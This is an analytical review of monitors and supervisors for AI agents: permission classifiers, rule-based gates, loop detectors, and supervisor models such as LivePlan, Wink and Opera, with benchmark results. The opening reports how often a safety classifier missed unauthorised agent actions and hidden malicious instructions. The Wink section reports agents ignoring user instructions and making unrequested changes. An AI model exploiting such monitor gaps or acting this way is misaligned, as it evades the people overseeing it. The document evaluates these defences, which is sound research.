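After the safety organisation Apollo Research found successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. This cut the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks from 12 to 7 percent. In a separate test of hidden malicious instructions, no attack succeeded in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result, since only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode.

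The error rate also depends heavily on how hard the cases are. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary source, summarises an independent stress test in which auto mode missed 81.0 percent of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8 percent of authorised ones. The classifier missed 70.3 percent even of the unauthorised actions it judged. The testers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. They suggest the classifier is weakest when the user's permission is ambiguous, which fits Anthropic's account of the misses.

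### Fixed rules and model judges on the same tasks

The experiment by He et al. also tested simpler safeguards, which allows a direct comparison. One used the agent's own model to judge each call, and another used AgentSpec rules. The table shows total violations and average completion rates across four models. The file and document tasks come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long, multi-step tasks.

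| Tasks | Violations: no check / model judge / rules | Tasks completed: no check / model judge / rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 93 / 82 / 50 | 55.5% / 56.0% / 57.0% |
| Retail | 71 / 69 / 52 | 39.3% / 32.9% / 35.5% |
| Files and documents | 141 / 98 / 110 | 18.0% / 12.8% / 15.1% |

Rules prevented far more violations than the model judge on airline and retail tasks, where the policies are explicit. The model judge did slightly better on the file and document tasks, but the agent completed the fewest tasks with it. Neither method stopped every violation, and both lowered task completion outside the airline tasks. The judge was no stronger than the agent, so a stronger judge might have done better.

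The two methods cost about the same to run. Airline tasks cost an average of about 12 cents with either safeguard and about 11 cents with no check. The methods differ more in preparation. Somebody has to write and test each rule, as the faulty baggage gate shows, while a classifier can work from a general description of what to block. Many systems can use both, with rules for anything that can be checked against the records and a model for judging what the user meant.

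A check on a tool call covers only part of what the call causes, whichever method it uses. Zheng and colleagues tested three such checks: a model judging each call, a set of text patterns, and a system that tracked where data came from. These detected 34 to 40 percent of violations, while ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the operating system, detected 77.2 percent. The three checks did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but much worse when a program started by the agent broke it. Nearly half of the 38 rules also depended on the order of events, such as running the tests after the latest edit and before a commit. A check that looks at one call at a time has no record of earlier events.

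## Rule-based monitors that watch the whole run

To catch loops, stagnation and skipped steps, a monitor has to keep a record of the run and apply its rules to that record, because each step is usually acceptable on its own. A coding agent that reads the same file for the tenth time, or searches for thirty steps without editing anything, is probably stuck, although each read or search would pass a gate. Submitting a patch (a finished set of changes to the code) is also legitimate unless the agent never tested it.

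Ordinary code can check the whole run in milliseconds, without a second model. The hard part is writing rules that distinguish a stuck agent from a thorough one, because both repeat themselves.

### Counting repeated calls

The simplest rule limits how often an agent can repeat an identical tool call. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes it for agents on low-code platforms, whose users often can't program and so can't debug a failing agent. If the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments a set number of times, such as three, a monitor takes control and hands the task to a person. Xu also suggests a handover when a run takes unusually long or a task is too complex or risky for the agent. The person receives the conversation, the original request, any partial results and a summary of what the agent was attempting and which rule triggered the handover.

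Xu's paper is mainly a proposal. It reports that a monitor raised the success rate from 75.8 to 83.6 percent, but the monitor handed over only 3 of 517 runs, and only one of those succeeded. One successful handover can't explain a gain of about 40 runs. The average run also lasted between 10 and 123 microseconds, far too short for a call to a language model, so the test was presumably a simulation. The test covered a single predefined type of failure.

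An identical call is not always a loop. An agent that runs the tests after each edit sends the same command every time and may learn something new every time. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore compares the result as well as the call. If $a_t$ is the call at step $t$, $o_t$ is its result, and $\kappa$ removes differences in formatting, each step has the signature

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\ o_t)$$

and step $t$ is a repeat if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times but never marks the one it finds as visited, so every search returns the same coordinates. The last two searches add no information.

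*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a check that takes less compute. The harness turns each tool name and its arguments into a short fingerprint and keeps the fingerprints of the last 20 calls. If an agent keeps trying to read a file that doesn't exist, the harness detects this within three repetitions. Its older safeguards counted uses of the same type of tool, whatever the arguments, and took many more steps to react. The fingerprint leaves out the result, so repeated test runs could also set off the newer check.

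After a monitor finds a loop, the agent still has to take a better action. This was easy in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that analyses genetic sequencing data with open models. Its model tended to repeat a tool call instead of recognising that a step was complete. The harness responded with a message that made the model write a summary, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases.

An agent with unfinished work needs a new approach, and trying one uses up steps. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) tests a "loop breaker" that makes agents operating a desktop computer switch to another way of interacting with the screen or change strategy altogether. The table shows how the loop breaker changed success rates, in percentage points, under three step limits.

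| Step limit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | +1.4 | −6.2 |
| 50 | +1.4 | +4.2 |
| 100 | 0.0 | +1.8 |

Sonnet rarely looped, and with 100 steps it had time to recover by itself. Gemini looped often. The loop breaker helped it when it had 50 steps, but 15 steps were too few for the extra actions. The right rule therefore depends on both the model and how much of the run is left.

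### The run as a graph and as a string of phases

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two records that show whether an agent is working through its task in a sensible order, which counting repeats does not show.

Graphectory is a graph of an agent's run. Each node is a distinct action, meaning a tool called with particular arguments, and arrows connect the nodes in the order the agent acted. If the agent repeats an earlier action, the arrow leads back to an existing node, so a loop of any length becomes a cycle in the graph. A separate set of arrows connects each folder to its files and each file to its blocks of code. These arrows show when an agent keeps going in and out of the same folders.

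The other record, Langutory, reduces the run to a string of letters: L for localization (finding the faulty code), P for patching and V for validation. Two agents that fixed the same bug in Django, a framework for building websites, produced these strings:

$$L_5P_5LPV \qquad\qquad L_6P$$

The agent on the left took five steps to find the code and five to edit it, then looked again, made another edit and tested the result. The agent on the right took six steps to find the code, made one edit and submitted it without testing. A monitor can detect skipped validation when the V is missing, and stagnation when a subscript is large.

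Fixed rules assign the letters, taking earlier steps into account. Running a Python script counts as localization before the first edit, when the agent is presumably reproducing the bug, and as validation afterwards.

Liu, Chen and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs by two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models. In one run, the agent tried 183 failing edits on a single file and stopped only when it reached its spending limit. Wasteful patterns were also common in successful runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed more of them than weaker models while solving more tasks. The researchers inspected a sample by hand and judged that none of the suspicious patterns detected during validation was a real inefficiency. A suspicious pattern is therefore weak evidence that a run will fail.

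They also built a monitor that sent the agent a fixed message when it looped, stalled or skipped a phase. They tested it on 86 tasks where SWE-agent had repeatedly shown these problems. Success rose by between 6.9 and 23.5 points across three models, which amounts to roughly 19 solved tasks instead of 9. The comparison favours the monitor, because without it a task counted as solved only if the agent had succeeded in every one of several runs. The share of runs with loops fell by more than 90 points, but part of that fall is automatic, because the monitor deletes from the record the step that completes a loop.

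### How LivePlan steps in

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) developed this monitor into LivePlan, which adds a second model as an adviser. Rules decide whether the run is in trouble, and the adviser only suggests what to do next. The researchers separate the two jobs because a model asked to both diagnose and correct a run has an incentive to find a problem, even when the run is going well.

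LivePlan divides localization into navigation (looking for the fault) and reproduction (triggering the bug to confirm it). It also adds the agent's reasoning to the graph, so it can detect repeated thoughts as well as repeated actions. Its rules cover ten signs of trouble, which the researchers call drifts.

| Kind of drift | Signals | What happens to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | Patching before localization; finishing without a patch; submitting without validation | The harness blocks it |
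| Oscillation | Repeated cycles of reasoning; repeated cycles of actions | The harness blocks it |
| Long stagnation | More than seven steps in a row of navigation, reproduction, patching or validation (four signals) | The harness runs it and adds advice |
| Repeated action | Going back to an earlier action, such as viewing the same code again | The harness runs it and adds advice |

At each step, LivePlan works as follows.

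1. The agent proposes an action. Before the harness runs it, the monitor provisionally adds it to the graph and the phase string and checks the rules.
2. If no rule matches, the harness runs the action and the monitor keeps the addition.
3. If a rule matches, LivePlan selects a fixed message for that drift. For a cycle of actions, the message points out that the result has probably not changed and asks for a better action.
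4. If at least five steps have passed since the adviser's last advice, LivePlan sends it the bug report, the recent steps, the latest advice and the fixed message. The adviser then writes advice for the next step only, and this replaces the fixed message.
5. If the drift is a plan violation or an oscillation, the harness withholds the action, the monitor discards its provisional addition, and the agent receives the advice. For any other drift, the harness runs the action and then adds the advice.

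After five blocks in a row, the harness lets the next action through with advice attached, so a mistaken rule can't stall the run forever.

The seven-step threshold comes from runs without LivePlan, where the longest stretch in a single phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones. These averages are less than two steps apart, so the threshold probably flags many runs that would have succeeded. That is a good reason to advise the agent rather than block it.

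LivePlan is better at choosing when to advise than at choosing which runs need advice. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software issues, its monitor called the adviser in 83 to 94 percent of runs. The strongest of the three agents solved 52.5 percent of the tasks without help, and its monitor called the adviser in 83.3 percent. So in at least 36 percent of tasks, the monitor called the adviser even though the agent had solved the task without help.

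### What LivePlan gained and lost

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues added LivePlan to SWE-agent and tested it with three models on the roughly 265 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They also tested two reduced versions. One kept the monitor but used only the fixed messages. The other dropped the monitor and called the adviser every five steps, much as the earlier systems SWE-PRM and Wink consult a model at regular intervals. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the change in percentage points.

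| Agent's model | No help | Monitor with fixed advice | Periodic adviser | Full LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 (+3.2) | 28.8 (+7.0) | 34.1 (+12.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 (+5.8) | 26.1 (+13.0) | 28.4 (+15.2) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 (+1.7) | 54.5 (+2.0) | 58.0 (+5.5) |

Success on SWE-bench Verified rose by 11.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, 10.6 for Gemini and 5.0 for MiniMax with the full system, the only version tested there. MiniMax's smaller gain is consistent with its runs having fewer problems to correct. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan detected oscillation in 96 percent of DeepSeek-V3's runs but only 10 percent of MiniMax's, and plan violations in 81 percent against 2 percent.

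Longer runs may explain part of DeepSeek-V3's gain. Its average run on Pro grew from 16 steps to 30, partly because LivePlan stopped it from skipping validation. Longer runs can't explain the other two gains, because Gemini's runs shrank from 75 steps to 47 and MiniMax's stayed at 47.

The next table counts the tasks on Pro that each version gained or lost compared with the agent's run without help.

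| Agent's model | Fixed advice: gained / lost | Periodic adviser: gained / lost | Full LivePlan: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 / 16 | 35 / 16 | 33 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 / 13 | 42 / 11 | 38 / 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15 / 15 | 22 / 17 | 21 / 7 |

LivePlan rescued slightly fewer tasks than the periodic adviser did. It came out ahead because it lost far fewer successes.

The researchers trace some of the periodic adviser's losses to bad advice. In one case, the agent had just viewed the faulty code when the adviser told it to keep exploring. The adviser didn't tell it to start patching until five steps later, when the agent had already decided to give up.

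Even without advice, agents fail some tasks that they solved on another run. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues ran the agents twice on Pro without help. Their figures imply that about 13 of DeepSeek-V3's successes, and about 16 each of Gemini's and MiniMax's, became failures on the other run. The agents lost about as many successes with the periodic adviser or the fixed messages, so neither clearly did more harm than rerunning the agent without help. They lost fewer with LivePlan, which suggests that it made them more reliable on tasks they could already solve some of the time.

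### How much of the gain comes from monitoring

The adviser was stronger than the agent's own model in every pairing. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues consider a stronger adviser "a prerequisite for meaningful intervention". The full gain of 5.5 to 15.2 points therefore can't be credited to monitoring alone.

A strong adviser was not enough by itself either. In SAGE, a rival method, the same advisers read a finished run and wrote a new plan, and the agent started again with it. Success fell by 3.0 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1 for MiniMax, but rose by 5.0 for Gemini. In one case, Gemini received a plan to edit a file that did not exist and spent its first ten steps looking for it.

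The version with fixed messages, which gained 1.7 to 5.8 points, is a better measure of what the monitor contributes because it uses no second model. That gain may also reflect the harness blocking some actions and the messages being written by people who knew how coding agents fail. A second estimate comes from comparing the full system with the periodic adviser, since both used the same adviser. The full system scored higher by 5.3 points for DeepSeek-V3, 2.3 for Gemini and 3.4 for MiniMax. By either estimate, the monitor adds a few points. Adding the adviser to the monitor gained more, at 9.1, 9.5 and 3.8 points in the same order.

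The gain from fixed messages is also less certain. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 80 to 88 percent of tasks where both runs without help had the same outcome. On these tasks, fixed messages added 0.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 (a single task), 3.8 for Gemini and nothing for MiniMax, while full LivePlan added 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. This test may understate the value of a simple reminder because it excludes tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, where a little help is most likely to matter.

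The study did not test the agent's own model as the adviser. That test would show whether the agent needed a more capable model or just specific advice at the right moment.

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) studied newer models in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* and found even less benefit from monitoring without a strong adviser. They built a monitor called ToolPulse and tested it on 90 bug fixes in Python, C++ and Java. They ran SWE-agent with three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, once on each task in each condition.

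| Response when the monitor fires | Tasks solved, of 270 | Useful change of course, as a share of eligible triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 101 | not measured |
| Short reminder of what the agent did | 105 | 67.8% |
| Reminder with a fixed suggestion | 104 | 59.2% |
| Reminder and tool result in a structured format | 99 | 52.6% |
| Advice written by a small, fast model | 103 | 56.1% |

None of these success rates is clearly different from the rate without a monitor. The agents often changed course after a message, but the study does not show how often they would have done so anyway. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran without a monitor in a pilot study, it made the same call twice in a row on three occasions and moved on at the next step each time. After changing course, the agent still had to understand the fault to fix the bug.

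In this study, advice from a model did no better than a short reminder, whereas LivePlan's adviser was clearly better than fixed messages. A difference in the advisers' strength is a plausible explanation, but the two studies also used different agent models, tasks and triggers.

### Triggers that fire on reasonable repetition

Besides exact repeats, ToolPulse detects looser kinds of repetition. One detector labels each action, for example as "search", "edit" or "test run with failure", and fires when the same sequence of labels occurs three times in a row. Another represents each step with numbers for the tool, its arguments, the length of the reasoning and the result, the running time and whether there was an error, and fires when three successive stretches of the run are all similar enough. A third fires when an error recurs and the agent has changed nothing in between. Yang and colleagues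 also measured how often their monitor raised a false alarm.

A separate language model, Kimi K3, judged whether the looser triggers were justified.

| Trigger | Runs affected, of 1,080 | Times it fired | Judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 34 | 164 | not judged |
| Same sequence of labels three times | 42 | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Three similar stretches | 570 | 1,841 | 700 (38%) |
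| Same error with no change in between | 101 | 154 | 42 (27%) |

Exact repetition is the easiest trigger to justify, but it occurred in only 3 percent of runs. The detector for similar stretches flagged more than half of the runs and was wrong more than a third of the time. Most of its alarms came from the condition with model-written advice, where it often fired at several consecutive steps, so the 1,841 cases are not independent.

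Repetition is normal when an agent fixes a bug, because it edits, tests and edits again. An error message may even be the intended result, if the agent is trying to reproduce the bug. In the pilot study, the monitor sent the agent a reminder to think about the cause after every failed call. On one task the testing program pytest was missing, and the agent installed it when running without the monitor. The reminder interrupted this sensible repair, so the monitored agent first tried to write code that avoided the problem and installed pytest only after several more failures.

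After the pilot, Yang and colleagues raised the threshold for identical calls from two to three, to give the agent a chance to correct itself, and changed the error rule to require that an error recur. They found no rule reliable enough to detect excessive searching during a run, since some tasks require a broad search. They looked for it afterwards by selecting searches with unusually long results or running times, but the judge considered only 799 of these 3,191 steps excessive.

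LivePlan's stagnation rule has the same weakness. In one task, the monitor called the adviser at step 14 because MiniMax had been reading code without editing any. The adviser correctly named all five parts of the repair and told the agent to begin. The agent made some of the changes, later decided that a correct one was wrong, undid it and submitted an incomplete patch. In a run without LivePlan, it kept reading until step 24 and then solved the task. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's inability to follow good advice. An equally good explanation is that the monitor interrupted reading that the agent needed to do.

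The same kind of rule worked well when the agent really was stuck. On another task, DeepSeek-V3 had written an incomplete patch and then spent its time on test scripts that would not run. Without LivePlan, it kept working on the scripts and failed at step 55. With LivePlan, the monitor detected the long validation phase at step 22, and the adviser told the agent to leave the tests and inspect the main code. The agent submitted a correct patch at step 33.

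### A prompted check and a programmed one in the same agent

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Minitap that combines a self-monitoring prompt with a programmed loop detector. The system divides the work of operating an Android phone among five model-based agents. The decision-making agent receives a history of its earlier decisions and their results. It is prompted to review this history first, to try another approach when something keeps failing, and to work out why an action failed before attempting it again.

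The loop detector works alongside the prompt. After each action, it computes a fingerprint of the screen, ignoring the clock so that a change of minute does not count as progress. It fires in any of three cases:

- The agent has taken the same action on the same screen at least three times in the last 12 moves.
- Three actions in a row have left the screen unchanged.
- The last eight moves have involved no more than two different screens.

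When the detector fires, the harness adds a warning, with the evidence for it, to the agent's input. If it fires again before the agent has reached a new screen, the harness marks the current part of the task as failed and requests a new plan. The model can ignore the warning but not the failure mark or the request for a new plan.

Favreau and colleagues tested the system on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, with two runs per task. It succeeded 79.4 percent of the time with the loop detector and 80.0 percent without it. The interval for this 0.6-point difference runs from −5.0 to +6.1, so the detector had no measurable effect. It fired in only 22 of 232 runs on the full set of 116 tasks, which left little room for it to change the success rate.

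This experiment shows that the detector added little to an agent that already had the prompt. Favreau and colleagues never removed the prompt while keeping the detector, so the result does not show that the prompt prevented loops. The division of labour may have prevented them instead. When a single agent did all the work with every added mechanism switched off, repetitive loops accounted for 20 of its 105 failures. Restoring the other mechanisms but not the division of labour still left success 26.1 points below the full system, though the loop detector was inactive in that version too.

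The tests used an early version of the system. After changes to its instructions, tools and final check of the result, the final version succeeded in 98.0 percent of runs on all 116 tasks. Favreau and colleagues did not repeat the tests on the final version.

Developers can also reduce loops by training the model. Favreau and colleagues note that the method in *DeLoop* cut the share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B looped from 57.3 to 6.1 percent. A loop detector can help a model trained this way much less, just as the loop breaker could do little to help Sonnet 4.6 when that model had 100 steps.

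## A second model as supervisor

LivePlan's adviser raised success more than fixed messages did, but it was also a stronger model than the agent it advised. An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University removed that difference in strength by using the same model for both jobs, and also tested an agent that assessed its own progress.

### One model as designer and supervisor

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026), in *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to design a battery pack with the largest possible capacity from standard cylindrical cells. The pack had to supply 400 volts and 48 amps, store at least 50 amp-hours (Ah), stay at or below 60°C and fit in a box of fixed size. After each attempt, ordinary software calculated the pack's performance and reported any requirement the design didn't meet.

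The difficulty is mostly about heat. Spacing the cells further apart cools the pack but leaves room for fewer of them. Adding cells in parallel also cools it, because each cell then carries less current. With $n$ cells in parallel, each with a capacity of 2.5 Ah and a resistance of 0.05 ohms,

$$\text{capacity} = 2.5\,n \text{ Ah}, \qquad \text{heat per cell} = \left(\frac{48}{n}\right)^2 \times 0.05 \text{ watts}$$

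Going from 20 to 75 cells in parallel raises the capacity from 50 to 187.5 Ah and cuts the heat per cell from 0.29 to 0.02 watts. An agent that keeps adjusting the spacing misses this better solution, a mistake design researchers call fixation.

The experiment compared three loops:

- In the plain loop, the agent submits a design, reads the results and tries again, up to 30 times. It may stop once the design is valid and it is confident that no meaningful improvement is possible.
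- The self-regulating loop adds instructions to set goals, plan and consider alternatives. After each attempt, the agent must assess whether it is improving, stalling or regressing, and name the main obstacle. It also receives a summary of its progress so far, so this loop differs from the plain one in more than its prompt.
- The supervised loop sends the summary to a second agent, which makes the same kind of assessment and suggests a strategy for the next design. The first agent can ignore the suggestion and still decides when to stop.

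Xu and colleagues ran each loop 30 times.

| Loop | Runs with a valid design | Mean capacity | Median capacity | Best design | Mean number of designs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29 | 72.07 Ah | 62.5 Ah | 135.0 Ah | 9.07 |
| Self-regulating | 30 | 106.08 Ah | 100.0 Ah | 192.5 Ah | 9.10 |
| Supervised | 30 | 141.17 Ah | 160.0 Ah | 187.5 Ah | 9.37 |

Self-regulation raised the mean by 34 Ah over the plain loop ($p = 0.001$), and the supervisor added another 35 Ah ($p = 0.005$), so about half of the total gain came without a second agent. Both p-values are below 0.017, the stricter threshold the researchers used because they made three comparisons. The paper's discussion section swaps the means of the plain and self-regulating loops, so a reader of that section alone could conclude that self-regulation made the designs worse.

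The size of the supervisor's own contribution is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 59 Ah. The supervisor seems to have helped mainly by leading more runs to the better strategy. None of the plain loop's designs reached 140 Ah, compared with 9 of the 30 self-regulated designs and 20 of the 30 supervised ones. The best design came from the self-regulating loop, without a supervisor, and matched the best that the researchers could construct.

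This result comes from one problem and one model. Solving the problem also depends heavily on a single insight, so a comment that the agent is stalling and that heat is the obstacle may help more here than in a task with many separate difficulties.

The loops tried nearly the same number of designs, and Xu and colleagues conclude that supervision did not significantly increase computation. That count leaves out the supervisor's calls to the model. The supervisor comments between designs, so a run with 9.37 designs includes about eight of these calls, nearly doubling the total. Counting designs makes sense for an engineering firm whose simulations cost far more than its language models, but it leaves open whether the improvement came from having a supervisor or from the additional thinking.

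### Wink at Meta

Meta tested a supervisor on its engineers' everyday work. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) starts with hundreds of coding-agent runs that users had marked with a "dislike" and sorts the problems into three classes. In specification drift, the agent ignores instructions or makes changes that nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mostly loops. In tool call failures, the agent keeps sending faulty requests without correcting them.

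Classifiers based on language models found at least one of these problems in 29.2 percent of about 43,000 runs. Agents ignored instructions in 16.0 percent of runs, had tool calls fail in 14.0 percent, made unrequested changes in 6.6 percent and looped in 5.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, the more capable model, ignored instructions less often than Sonnet 4.5 (13.2 against 18.7 percent of runs) but looped more often (3.6 against 2.2 percent).

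Wink supervises a run as follows.

1. At fixed intervals, the harness sends the trajectory so far to an observer model. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. The observer reports whether the run shows one of the listed problems.
3. If it does, the system writes guidance in plain text, as a set of things to do and to avoid.
4. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks whether guidance has arrived. If so, it adds the text to the conversation as a reminder that the user doesn't see.

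In one case, a user asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code by hand. After receiving guidance to call the tool with the right settings, it did so. Wink never blocks the agent, so it doesn't slow the work down, but its advice can arrive late, and sometimes the agent had already recovered.

Nanda and colleagues used a judging model to examine 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. The model classified the agent as having recovered in 90.9 percent of runs with one intervention and 79.1 percent of runs with more than one.

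The researchers also ran Wink on a random half of live traffic for 15 days. With Wink, 5.07 percent of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29 percent without it. Tokens per session fell by 5.3 percent, and engineers had to step in 4.2 percent less often. These three differences are statistically significant, but the 4.3 percent drop in running time is not.

The results differ mainly because the recovery rate was measured without a control group. The judge counted a run as recovered if, within the next 15 steps, the agent stopped showing the problem and made clear progress. Agents often do this without help, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did each time it repeated a call in the ToolPulse pilot. These recoveries also happen in the half of the randomized test without Wink, so comparing the two halves subtracts them.

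The randomized test also averages over all sessions, including the many in which nothing went wrong, so even a large effect on the sessions with problems would look small. The 90.9 percent figure is inflated by how the researchers grouped the runs. An agent that does not recover after the first intervention is likely to trigger a second, which moves its run into the other group. The rate for both groups together is 84.9 percent.

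In a separate experiment, the observer checked every run in both groups, but Wink gave guidance in only one. The observer found problems in 18.6 percent of checks without guidance and 15.1 percent with it, a reduction of about a fifth. This probably understates the effect on troubled runs, since guidance can't prevent the first problem that triggers it. The statistical test treated the checks as independent, although each run had about five, so the result is less certain than its very small $p$-value suggests.

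Nanda and colleagues also read a sample of runs that had not recovered. In 37 percent of these, the agent ignored the guidance. Another 22 percent ended prematurely, 19 percent ran into faults in the tools or the editor, and 11 percent involved difficult merge conflicts, where two sets of changes to the same code clash. In the remaining 11 percent, the agent misjudged its own state. Better advice would not help much when the agent ignores guidance, because the supervisor cannot control what the agent does next.

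The randomized test is good evidence that Wink made agents somewhat more efficient in real use. The test did not measure whether the finished code was correct, and it did not compare Wink with a simpler reminder.

### Supervisors for coding agents

*When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi, Tsay et al., 2025) introduced SWE-PRM, an influential early design of this kind. At regular intervals, a second model checks the agent's recent steps against a list of twelve common inefficiencies, such as redundant exploration, loops and failing to stop when the work is done. It then writes advice for the agent in ordinary language. LivePlan's periodic adviser followed the same pattern.

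In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built their own version of SWE-PRM to compare with a new supervisor. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B and the supervisor was the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three benchmarks: command-line tasks, 100 software issues and long engineering tasks.

| Supervisor | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
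| None | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9 | 77.7 | 36.6 |
| Opera without audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| Opera | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |

SWE-PRM gained 2.4 to 4.2 points, but its results varied by about as much between runs. This version also differed from the original by reviewing the work after events such as repeated errors, as well as at regular intervals.

Opera adds to the periodic review by keeping a note of each problem until the agent has solved it and by auditing its own advice. Each note describes one problem and includes evidence, a small proposed correction and a test for whether the problem is gone. A separate call to the supervising model can reject the note before the agent sees it. Because an agent can follow advice without fixing the fault, another audit must approve the evidence before Opera closes the note. In one example, the agent added the check that Opera had suggested,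 but the required test still failed, so the note stayed open.

Without the two audits, Opera did about as well as SWE-PRM. A large part of its advantage therefore seems to come from checking the advice, although the audits also use more computation.

Mei and colleagues also tested the agent's own model as the supervisor, which the LivePlan study did not do. On DeepSWE, this raised success by 6.2 points for both Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the supervisor, Qwen3.8-27B had gained 8.9 points, so about 70 percent of that gain did not require a stronger model. The much weaker Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from supervising itself on the benchmarks where it could solve at least some tasks, compared with at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A weak model presumably makes the same mistakes as a supervisor that it makes as an agent.

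### Advice from a stronger model

A strong adviser can also do part of the agent's work. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an adviser to the much weaker Qwen3-32B on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen solved 8.8 percent of the issues alone and 26.8 percent with general advice about strategy. When Opus could also suggest specific commands and code, Qwen solved 40.6 percent.

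The researchers compared the advice with the final patches on 50 of the tasks. More than 30 percent of the lines in the patch came directly from Opus in 23 cases with detailed advice and in one case with general advice. The higher success rate therefore reflects Opus's programming ability more than the agent's ability to correct its course. Even with general advice, the average cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28.

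To make supervision cheaper, Gandhi and colleagues trained small models to give general advice. Each model learned first from critiques that Opus wrote, then from pairs of its own critiques that Opus ranked. The table shows the percentage of issues that six agents solved with a 4-billion-parameter supervisor before and after this training.

| Agent | No supervisor | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
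|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

The untrained supervisor was the same size as the trained one and reviewed the same kind of work, but it helped much less. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success, while the trained supervisor raised it by 14.4 points. Having another model comment on the work therefore can't account for most of these gains. The quality of the advice also matters, and here it came originally from a stronger model.

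GLM-4.7-Flash is an exception, since more than half of its gain came from the untrained supervisor. This agent submitted a solution in 36 percent of its runs alone and 70 percent under the untrained supervisor. The system also reminded agents to submit soon when they were running out of steps, so some of the improvement may come from this reminder, which needs no second model. The figures also slightly overstate the benefit of supervision, because the researchers reported the better of two schedules, with reviews every five or every ten steps.

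### How much extra computation explains

A comparison that gives one side more computation can't show that supervision itself helped. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) makes this a rule. It credits a system of several communicating agents with a gain only if the system it beats used at least as much of the relevant resource, such as tokens, money or time. If a system that used less of that resource does equally well, *PACE* rules the gain out. In all other cases, the cause remains undetermined.

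*PACE* audits nine studies, mostly of debates between models. In 123 comparisons, the group of agents beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results. In one of the studies, average accuracy was 67.0 percent for a single answer, 71.5 percent for a debate among five agents, and 74.7 percent for a majority vote over five separate answers.

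By this rule, the battery experiment leaves the supervisor's contribution undetermined. An obvious alternative with about the same number of model calls is to run the self-regulating loop twice and keep the better battery, which is easy because the software measures the capacity. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation was 45.6 Ah, so the expected result is

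$$106.1 + 0.56 \times 45.6 \approx 132 \text{ Ah}$$

The supervised loop averaged 141 Ah, so its lead would shrink from 35 to about 9 Ah, too little to distinguish from chance with 30 runs. This estimate is rough because it counts calls, not tokens, and the second run would double the number of designs to simulate. Still, extra computation could plausibly explain most of the supervisor's advantage over self-regulation.

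There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from a supervisor that runs the same model and sees nothing new. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a basic result in information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the agent's context, and $M$ a message that another agent writes after reading $C$. Then

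$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message based only on the context can't reveal more about the answer than the context does. If a supervisor reads only the agent's trajectory, it can't add evidence to it.

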